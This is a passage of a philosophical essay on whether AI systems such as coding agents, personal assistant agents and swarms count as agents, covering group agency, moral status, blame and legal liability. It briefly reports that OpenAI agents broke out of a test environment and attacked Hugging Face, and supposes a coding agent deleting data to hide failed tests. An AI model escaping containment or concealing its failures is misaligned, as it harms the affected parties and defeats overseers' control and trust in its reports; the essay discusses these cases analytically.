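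The personal agent's row is the same as the coding agent's. A dot works for months instead of a day, but a day is already long enough to satisfy the requirement. A dot also finds things to do that nobody asked for, but this does less than one might expect to make its purposes its own. The user didn't ask it to check the price of the television, but OpenAI designed dots to look for ways to help, and scheduled checks give them regular chances to do it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could still count the refund as a new goal that the dot developed while pursuing an old one, provided that the new goal influenced what the dot did next. Cochrane would say that the refund means nothing apart from the user's wish to save money.

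A dot can be committed to a plan and still ask for approval, just as a man who has decided to buy a car may phone his wife before he signs. The user's permission works like the condition in Cohen and Levesque's weaker kind of commitment, so the dot can keep its goal for as long as the user still wants the refund. Tests like the ones with the investment portfolios would have to show whether it resists distraction.

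Nothing Muse does can reach the internet without approval from the Sentinel, a second agent that Meta put on the same machine. This raises an unusual problem about authorship. If Muse drafts a rude email and the Sentinel blocks it, Muse shouldn't get credit for holding back, although the combined product is safer. Meta keeps the Sentinel apart so that it can restrain Muse even when Muse's own judgement fails, which makes the block more like a bank clerk refusing a customer's cheque than like the customer having second thoughts. The block looks like Korsgaard's constitutional model, in which one part of the mind makes a proposal and another decides on it, only if we count the two as one agent.

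### When is a group an agent?

Large groups of AI agents, often called swarms, now work together on problems in mathematics and software. Christian List thinks that some groups are agents in addition to their members, so a table that lists only the individual members can leave out an agent.

In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List gives three conditions for agency: a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment in pursuit of them. A crowd flowing through a public square isn't a group agent, even though it may move in patterns that nobody in it intended. A company can be one, because its procedures let it form a view of its market and act on that view. List calls such groups the first artificial agents and mentions the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that survive. On his view, AI agents are therefore a new example of a familiar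 kind of agent.

It is tempting to reply that a company's goals are just its members' goals added up. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that they can't always be. Suppose three coding agents have to decide whether to replace a program's login system. They agree that they should do so only if the old login is insecure, the new one can import everybody's accounts, and the change fits the budget. Each agent doubts a different one of these:

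- Agent A accepts that the old login is insecure and that the accounts will import, but thinks the change is too expensive.
- Agent B accepts that the old login is insecure and that the change is affordable, but thinks the accounts won't import.
- Agent C accepts that the accounts will import and that the change is affordable, but thinks the old login is secure.

All three are against replacing the login, yet each condition has a two-to-one majority. If the group votes on the conditions and acts on the result, it will adopt a goal that every member rejects. If it votes on everything, it will hold that all three conditions are true and that it shouldn't do what they jointly require. The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and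 always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements.

To act coherently, a group must therefore sometimes depart from what its members think. The group's plan has an effect only because the members carry it out, but that doesn't make the plan irrelevant, since a person's plans also have an effect only through neurons. List's two-part test for causal control suggests how to find out whether the group's plan matters. We could let the three agents vote, secretly edit the recorded decision, and see what they do next. If they carry out the edited plan, the shared record controls what they do. If each goes back to its own opinion, the group is not an additional agent.

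A group can also reach an outcome its members disfavour without deciding anything. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments by Ariel Flint and colleagues in which language-model agents met in random pairs. Each agent picked a word from a shared pool and earned a reward if its partner picked the same one. The agents saw only their own recent meetings, and nobody told them that they belonged to a group. Some populations settled on a word that the agents disfavoured when asked individually. Others developed a strong preference for one of two words, although their individual members had no preference.

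The size of the group could change the result even when the model and the task stayed the same. Larger populations became more predictable in every case tested, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. This is a good reason not to predict a group's behaviour from one member's, but it isn't evidence that the group has a goal. Nothing in the population represents the shared word as something to aim for, and no agent acts on behalf of the whole. On List's conditions, the population is closer to the crowd in the square than to the three agents with a recorded decision.

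Franklin asked List whether the AI systems of 2026 show early signs of group agency. List called the developments scary for society and fascinating to study, then turned to aggregation as another explanation of what groups can do. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller took students' answers to multiple-choice exams and constructed an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer. The imaginary student did much better than the average real student.

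List explains this with Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 agents each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all run on one model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The improvement in the first case doesn't require the group to want anything. Miller's imaginary student likewise had no interest in passing. So when a swarm solves a problem that none of its members could solve alone, we learn that it combines their work well, but not whether it has goals.

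Toby Ord's explanation of swarms is more deflationary still. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes him as calling them a form of inference scaling, meaning a way to get better results by doing more computation when a model runs. In Ord's example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent did to reach the same performance. Each member therefore processed half as many, and the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, multiplying the number of agents by ten is worth

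10^λ ≈ 3 to 5

times as many tokens for one agent, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The rest goes on agents getting in one another's way, as happens in large teams of people. A company is also a way to get more work done per day, however, and it can be an agent all the same. Ord's figures tell us what a swarm costs, which is a separate matter from whether it has a shared plan.

The table's verdicts apply only to groups that are organised enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board that could have served as a shared record, but it wasn't a procedure for making decisions. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, distinguishes a swarm with one owner from agents that belong to different people and deal with one another. If Muse sells one person's car to another person's dot, the two agents may agree on a price that neither wanted, but their bargain doesn't make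 them one agent.

Even an organised group gets only "partly met" for persistence, because many swarms exist for a single task. A group that kept its records and procedures while its members changed would meet the criterion more fully, as a company does when its staff change. Whether the group has inner goal states is disputed, because a sceptic can say that only the members represent anything and that the shared plan is just text they read.

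List cares about this partly because of what he calls responsibility gaps, where a company or an AI system causes harm that nobody can trace to a particular person. The law can hold a company liable and make it pay compensation. It is less clear how to penalise a swarm, which may have no assets. List asks whether we should treat such harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to close the gap. Calling the swarm an agent wouldn't close the gap, because someone would still have to pay the compensation.

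### Changing one feature

Small changes to a system can alter some of the verdicts in the table but not others, which helps check what each verdict depends on.

Suppose a developer deletes the coding agent's notes at noon. The afternoon session can still read the program, including the morning's tests and edits, and work out that something was rewriting the settings file. But it can't tell that the morning session tried a quick fix and rejected it for wiping users' settings, so it may try the same fix again. Persistence drops to "partly met", and a commitment can outlast a session only if the code happens to reveal it. The deletion doesn't affect the model's inner states within a session or its ability to try another route when a test fails.

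A chatbot with lasting memory does better on persistence, but commitment also requires a trigger to act at the right time and a tendency to stick to remembered plans. OpenAI describes a background process called "dreaming", which goes through a user's past conversations and builds up what ChatGPT remembers. These memories are mostly about the user. Remembering that someone is a vegetarian helps the chatbot suggest a recipe, but it doesn't commit the chatbot to anything. Even if its memory includes a promise to send a shopping list on Friday, no list will arrive if the software runs only when the user writes and the user doesn't write that day. A dot's scheduled checks can provide the missing trigger.

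Letting a system revise its task has more complicated effects. A coding agent that may change only its methods can switch from one repair to another, while one that may also change its task could decide that the old login isn't worth repairing and start moving users to a new one. If it does this because the developer would want it to, it is still pursuing the developer's purpose, only more intelligently. If it may drop the developer's purpose too, it needs some other standard for choosing what to do, which will presumably come from its training. Someone who follows Watson could ask whether that standard is among the agent's values. Shea would still ask whether achieving the new goal helps sustain the agent, and so far it would not.

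More freedom to revise can also make an agent less committed. The agent that switches to a new login today might switch back tomorrow, leaving users with neither. So giving a system more freedom can make it more of an agent on one account and less of one on another.

Removing the need for approval would do little to make a dot more of an agent, just as a director doesn't become more of an agent when cheques no longer need a second signature. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules set by users and a separate check before a dot acts. Without these, a dot could send the refund request immediately. It would affect the world more and have more autonomy in Bent's sense, but its memory, plans and goals would be the same.

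### Agentic, agential and non-agentic systems

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) divides systems into three kinds. Non-agentic systems are tools that follow direct instructions or fixed algorithms and don't give the impression of agency. Agentic systems do give that impression, often because they use language models, but lack the deep autonomy of living things. Agential systems produce and maintain themselves, and all current examples are arguably biological.

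On this division, the thermostat is non-agentic, the bacterium and the adult human are agential, and the coding agent, the personal agent and the group of AI agents are agentic. The agential systems are exactly those marked "met" under self-maintenance, so this is the right place to draw the line if agency consists in self-maintenance. Gardner and Baulin also call much of what is called "Agentic AI" a facade, but someone who accepts a functional account would first want to know what inner states a system has.

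The distinction between agentic and non-agentic systems is weaker, because it depends on the impression a system makes. OpenAI presents dots as colourful, fuzzy characters with names. If it replaced them with a grey box and a progress bar, users might get a much weaker impression of agency, but the verdicts in the table would not change. The agentic category also groups a coding agent that follows its own notes with one that ignores them, as long as both are equally convincing.

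Gardner and Baulin argue against looking further. They say that a language model works by multiplying large arrays of numbers, and that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing mathematically precise to a description of this. That is fair for some uses of these words. Talk of planning can hide a mechanism, but it helped Hanna and Ameisen find one. Their claim that a model had planned to write "accountant" was precise enough to test by switching off particular internal features.

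In another 2025 classification, *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech reach a very different result. They combine Floridi and Sanders's definition with that of Barandiaran and colleagues to get four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They conclude that systems based on large models meet all four more fully than other kinds of AI do. But Barandiaran himself thinks that language models clearly fail his conditions.

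The disagreement arises because the merger changed those conditions. It dropped individuality, and normativity now means only that goals guide the system's behaviour. Wissuchek and Zschech accept that people initially set those goals, whereas for Barandiaran and colleagues the standard has to come from how the system itself works. A coding agent that repairs a program because a developer asked it to has normativity in Wissuchek and Zschech's sense but not in Barandiaran's, although both would describe what the agent did in much the same way.

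## Is there one right definition of agency?

Two people can agree about everything a coding agent does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. David Chalmers has suggested testing whether such a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the word "agent", Barandiaran would have little left to argue about with Wissuchek and Zschech, but Hattiangadi and Levinstein would still disagree about whether a language model could have beliefs. People who disagree about whether deleting an AI system could wrong it would also still disagree, because their dispute is moral.

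### Gold, weeds and jade

One definition could still be the right one if agency is a natural kind, a grouping that exists regardless of anyone's interests. Gold is the usual example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains why gold is dense and doesn't rust. People used the word for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons, and some were wrong about what counted as gold. A weed, by contrast, is a plant that a gardener doesn't want, so botanists have nothing to discover about what weeds really are.

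Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, treats agency more like gold. On this view, agency's essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which means representing what would happen if one took a given action. Davoody Beni calls this property "super-explanatory", because an essential property should explain many other features that members of the kind share. The definition is designed to cover both natural and artificial agents.

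A good candidate is to define an agent as something that can represent the results of actions it hasn't taken. An animal with this ability can find a detour, and it can stop pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it. A thermostat can't do this. A coding agent seems to do it when it predicts that an edit will wipe users' settings and chooses another. A chess computer would also count as an agent, because it works out what would follow from each possible move. A bacterium probably wouldn't, because it only compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a moment ago.

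Barandiaran would say that a definition that leaves out the bacterium has missed the essential property. Self-maintenance also explains a lot, including why an organism feeds and why things can go badly for it. Both properties may be essential, each to a different kind of thing. In 1863 a French chemist showed that people had been using the word "jade" for two minerals with different compositions, and "agent" could also turn out to cover two kinds.

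Another reason to doubt that agency is a single kind is that its features usually occur together in animals but not in machines. A fox keeps itself alive, pursues goals, lasts for years and learns from its mistakes, so a biologist who finds one of these features can expect the others. A coding agent, however, can make plans without maintaining itself. On this view, "agent" is a convenient summary of many facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them, much as Parfit thought that personal identity just consists in other facts. The summary works well for people and foxes, but for an unfamiliar machine it is safer to ask about each fact separately.

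### Sebo's levels

Jeff Sebo made a similar recommendation at the IVADO symposium. According to Facal, he distinguished three levels of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some ability to adapt. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which we associate most closely with adult humans, adds the ability to assess beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. Sebo concluded that we should stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and ask about the capacities that matter for the question at hand.

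This leaves open which level matters for moral status and which for responsibility. If a system has beliefs and desires but can't revise them in light of reasons, we still don't know whether we may delete it or whether it makes sense to blame it. Sebo said the two higher levels are more closely connected to moral status and responsibility, but the two questions can have different answers. Most people think we owe something to a dog but that a dog can't be morally responsible.

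Each level also builds on the one below, which may not suit language models. A model can write a competent assessment of its reasons even though people dispute whether it has any desires to assess. Dung's profile avoids this problem by scoring each dimension separately, but it doesn't show which scores matter for which purpose either.

One way to make progress is to ask what a concept is for. In *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, Kelley (2026) argues that the concept of intentional action helps us decide which parts of someone's behaviour to judge first. Kelley thinks this explains the results of a well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the programme harms it, but few say that he helped it intentionally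 if the programme helps it. If Kelley is right, someone who says that an AI system deleted a file intentionally has already begun to judge the system, even if they only wanted to predict what it would do next.

### Predicting harm

A company deciding whether to give a coding agent access to its database needs to know what the agent will do there. If the agent wrongly deletes data in one session out of 1,000, and the company runs 5,000 sessions a day, it will lose data about five times a day, whether or not the agent feels anything. At the symposium, the AI safety researcher Tegan Maharaj argued that consciousness isn't required for the forms of agency that matter in many safety contexts, and that features such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world are useful technical indicators. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly points out that a robot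 can carry out complex tasks in a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

The company also needs to know what causes the behaviour, because the agent may soon face conditions that nobody has tested. Clearer folder names will help if the agent deletes data because it misreads the current ones, but not if it deletes data to hide failed tests. Inner states that function as beliefs and goals can be among these causes, so a functional account is useful whenever it improves predictions of what the agent will do. The account doesn't need to include authorship or purposes of the agent's own, since a goal that developers instilled by mistake can do as much damage as one the agent chose.

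### Moral status without consciousness

Moral status is a different question, about whether we can owe something to a system for its own sake. Philosophers call something a moral patient if others can have duties to it, and a moral agent if it can have duties itself. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Many people think that only sentient beings, those with experiences that feel good or bad to them, can be moral patients.

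Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that "robust agency" is enough to make something a moral patient, even without consciousness. They also see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have it. Robust agency is the ability to pursue goals using certain cognitive states and processes, and it comes in intentional, reflective and rational forms.

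Each form of agency might matter for a different reason. An intentional agent has desires, and on one leading theory of welfare, its life goes better when those desires are satisfied, whether or not it notices. This would explain how we can wrong the dead by breaking promises to them. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own desires, and care about how others relate to it. A rational agent can make agreements and act on principles, which in Immanuel Kant's ethics entitles it to a kind of respect that goes beyond compassion.

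Because Long and colleagues then discuss robust agency in general, it is easy to combine a weak sense of the term in one premise with a strong sense in the other. Let us say there is a 10% chance that intentional agency is enough for moral status, and a further 20% chance that only rational agency is enough. We are 60% confident that some system has intentional agency and 20% confident that it has rational agency. If these judgements are independent, the chance that its agency gives it moral status is

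0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.10

or 10%. Someone who noticed only that "robust agency" has a 30% chance of being enough, and that the system has a 60% chance of being "robustly agentic", would get 18%. The numbers are invented, but the mistake would be just as easy to make with real ones.

*Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* objects that welfare seems to require that things can be better or worse for someone, and that if a system experiences nothing when its goals fail, it is hard to see who is worse off.

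In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that anything capable of possessing a welfare good, such as a satisfied desire, has welfare, even if it has no experiences. A person's life can improve while she is in a dreamless sleep, for instance because her daughter gets the job they were both hoping for. They question why having welfare should require experience at all if welfare can rise without any change in experience. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then give it a single unchanging experience of a white field. It would be strange if this made its satisfied desires start to matter.

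Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, agrees that the white field makes no difference, but only because it is the wrong kind of experience. If the being felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted, we would think its life had improved. Veit accepts that satisfying a desire can benefit someone who doesn't feel the satisfaction, but thinks only a sentient subject can benefit. For example, health is plausibly a welfare good and an orchid can be healthy, yet few people think orchids have welfare.

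The orchid is a good counterexample to the claim that having any welfare good is enough, but it is less effective against the claim that desires are enough, because an orchid doesn't want anything. Veit also argues that satisfying a desire we had never been conscious of wouldn't benefit us, because the desire would be alien to us. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict is fully conscious of his craving and it is still alien to him, so a desire may be someone's own because they endorse it, not because they experience it. That would help the case for reflective agents more than the case for systems that merely have goals.

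*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that a system with lasting commitments might have a direct moral claim on us under theories of welfare based on agency or desire. Deleting it without preserving its contents might then harm it. But the paper doesn't claim that such a system would have full moral status, or that people would have to refrain from shutting it down or correcting it.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens count as free and equal persons because they have two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good, or of what makes a life worthwhile. They argue that neither power requires sentience, and that an AI system with both would be a person, although its claims on others would differ from a human's. They don't think that current systems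 have these powers or that future systems will acquire them by accident.

This argument requires much more than goal-directed behaviour, including persistence, because someone exercises the two powers over a lifetime. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that a model instance lasting a few minutes could be sentient, but doubt that it could be a person. One could also object that if Rawls's account counts machines that feel nothing as persons, the account is flawed. Lazar briefly defended that view in earlier work, but both now reject it because it would base political status on a controversial theory of the mind, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

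### Blame

If blame requires authorship, we can't yet justify blaming a coding agent that wipes users' settings, because it is disputed whether it authors any of its actions. We can still say that it wiped the settings, find out why and stop it from doing so again. We can also blame the people involved for their own mistakes, such as letting the agent edit live data without a backup. But if everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, which is the kind of responsibility gap that List worries about.

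Keshet thinks that responsibility requires states that mean something to the system itself. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, is more open to artificial moral agents, arguing that the capacities moral agency needs, such as having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons, don't require consciousness. But *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), also by Semler, argues that an agent without consciousness would differ from us in its feelings and moral status, and that this gives us reason to require humans to make certain decisions. A judge who passes a harsh sentence can feel remorse if it turns out to be unjust. A system without feelings might admit and correct the same error, but it would be taking responsibility less fully.

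If blame were only a tool for improving behaviour, we could blame anything that improves as a result, which would make blame too easy to justify. A developer can improve a coding agent by giving it a low score in training, but that looks more like adjusting a machine than holding someone responsible.

### Legal status

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and can bind that person to a contract. An estate agent, for example, owes the seller loyalty and mustn't secretly work for the buyer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought carefully about getting a system to do what its user wants and no more, but have thought much less about loyalty or the other people the system deals with.

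The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label, not a legal status. As Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises the argument, current AI systems have no legal personality, so they can't give legal assent, own property, act as trustees or bear responsibility in their own right. If a criminal hijacks a company's AI agent and uses it to empty someone's bank account, the developer or company is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, added to the risk. To protect such victims, McCullagh suggests that lawmakers consider compulsory insurance or strict liability, which doesn't require a victim to prove fault.

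McCullagh's argument concerns what the law is, and legislators can change the law. Legal personality has never closely followed agency in the philosophers' sense. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, though the river has no beliefs or goals, and slave-owning societies denied legal personality to people who had both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) accordingly separates legal agency, which concerns the external conditions under which entities interact, from moral agency, which concerns their motives.

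Some scholars want to use this flexibility. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to break the law even when their principals ordered them to. These AIs would have legal duties without being legal persons. Arbel and colleagues go further and propose AI-run companies that could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in their own names. Their reasons are practical and don't depend on AI consciousness, since they think penalties can deter any competent system that pursues goals.

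A fine deters an AI-run company only if the company has enough to lose. If it can make $50,000 by breaking a rule and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $500,000 to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. A company with only $100,000 can't pay that. Its expected loss is at most $10,000, so it gains by breaking the rule however large the official penalty is. Deterrence by fines therefore requires well-funded companies, or owners and insurers who pay the rest. It also requires systems with stable goals, but not systems with authorship of their actions.

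Under a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2025). They can still present other evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. A court can apply this rule without deciding whether the system is an agent in any sense.

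### Moving between senses

Because "agent" has more than one meaning, an argument can go wrong by switching between them. For example, someone might argue that a coding agent is an agent because it pursues goals flexibly, that agents are responsible for what they do, and that the coding agent is therefore responsible for what it does. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first claim uses "agent" in a behavioural sense and the second uses it for beings that own their actions.

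Air Canada came close to this argument in a real case. A chatbot on its website gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about fares, and he bought an expensive ticket because of it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) reports that the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a suggestion it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a gap in responsibility that people overlook because they wrongly treat something as a moral agent. If the tribunal had accepted the suggestion, Moffatt would have had a claim only against the chatbot, which had no money to compensate him.

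People can make the same mistake about interests, for example by concluding that if a dot "wants" to get a refund, cancelling the request would be unkind to it. The dot's goal explains why it checks the shop's policy, but showing that failure would be bad for the dot takes a further argument. Agency alone doesn't make something a person either. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats it as only one of three necessary conditions, along with self-awareness and an understanding of other minds.

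The reverse mistake can be dangerous. A manager might wrongly conclude that a language model won't work around the company's security rules because it has no real intentions and so isn't an agent. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, whether or not they had real intentions.

Moving from one sense of agency to another isn't always a mistake, however. Long and colleagues also go from agency to moral status, but they support the step by arguing that satisfying a desire can benefit whoever has it, even if nobody feels anything. Veit can dispute that premise directly. Air Canada, by contrast, didn't explain why it thought it wasn't liable, according to the tribunal.
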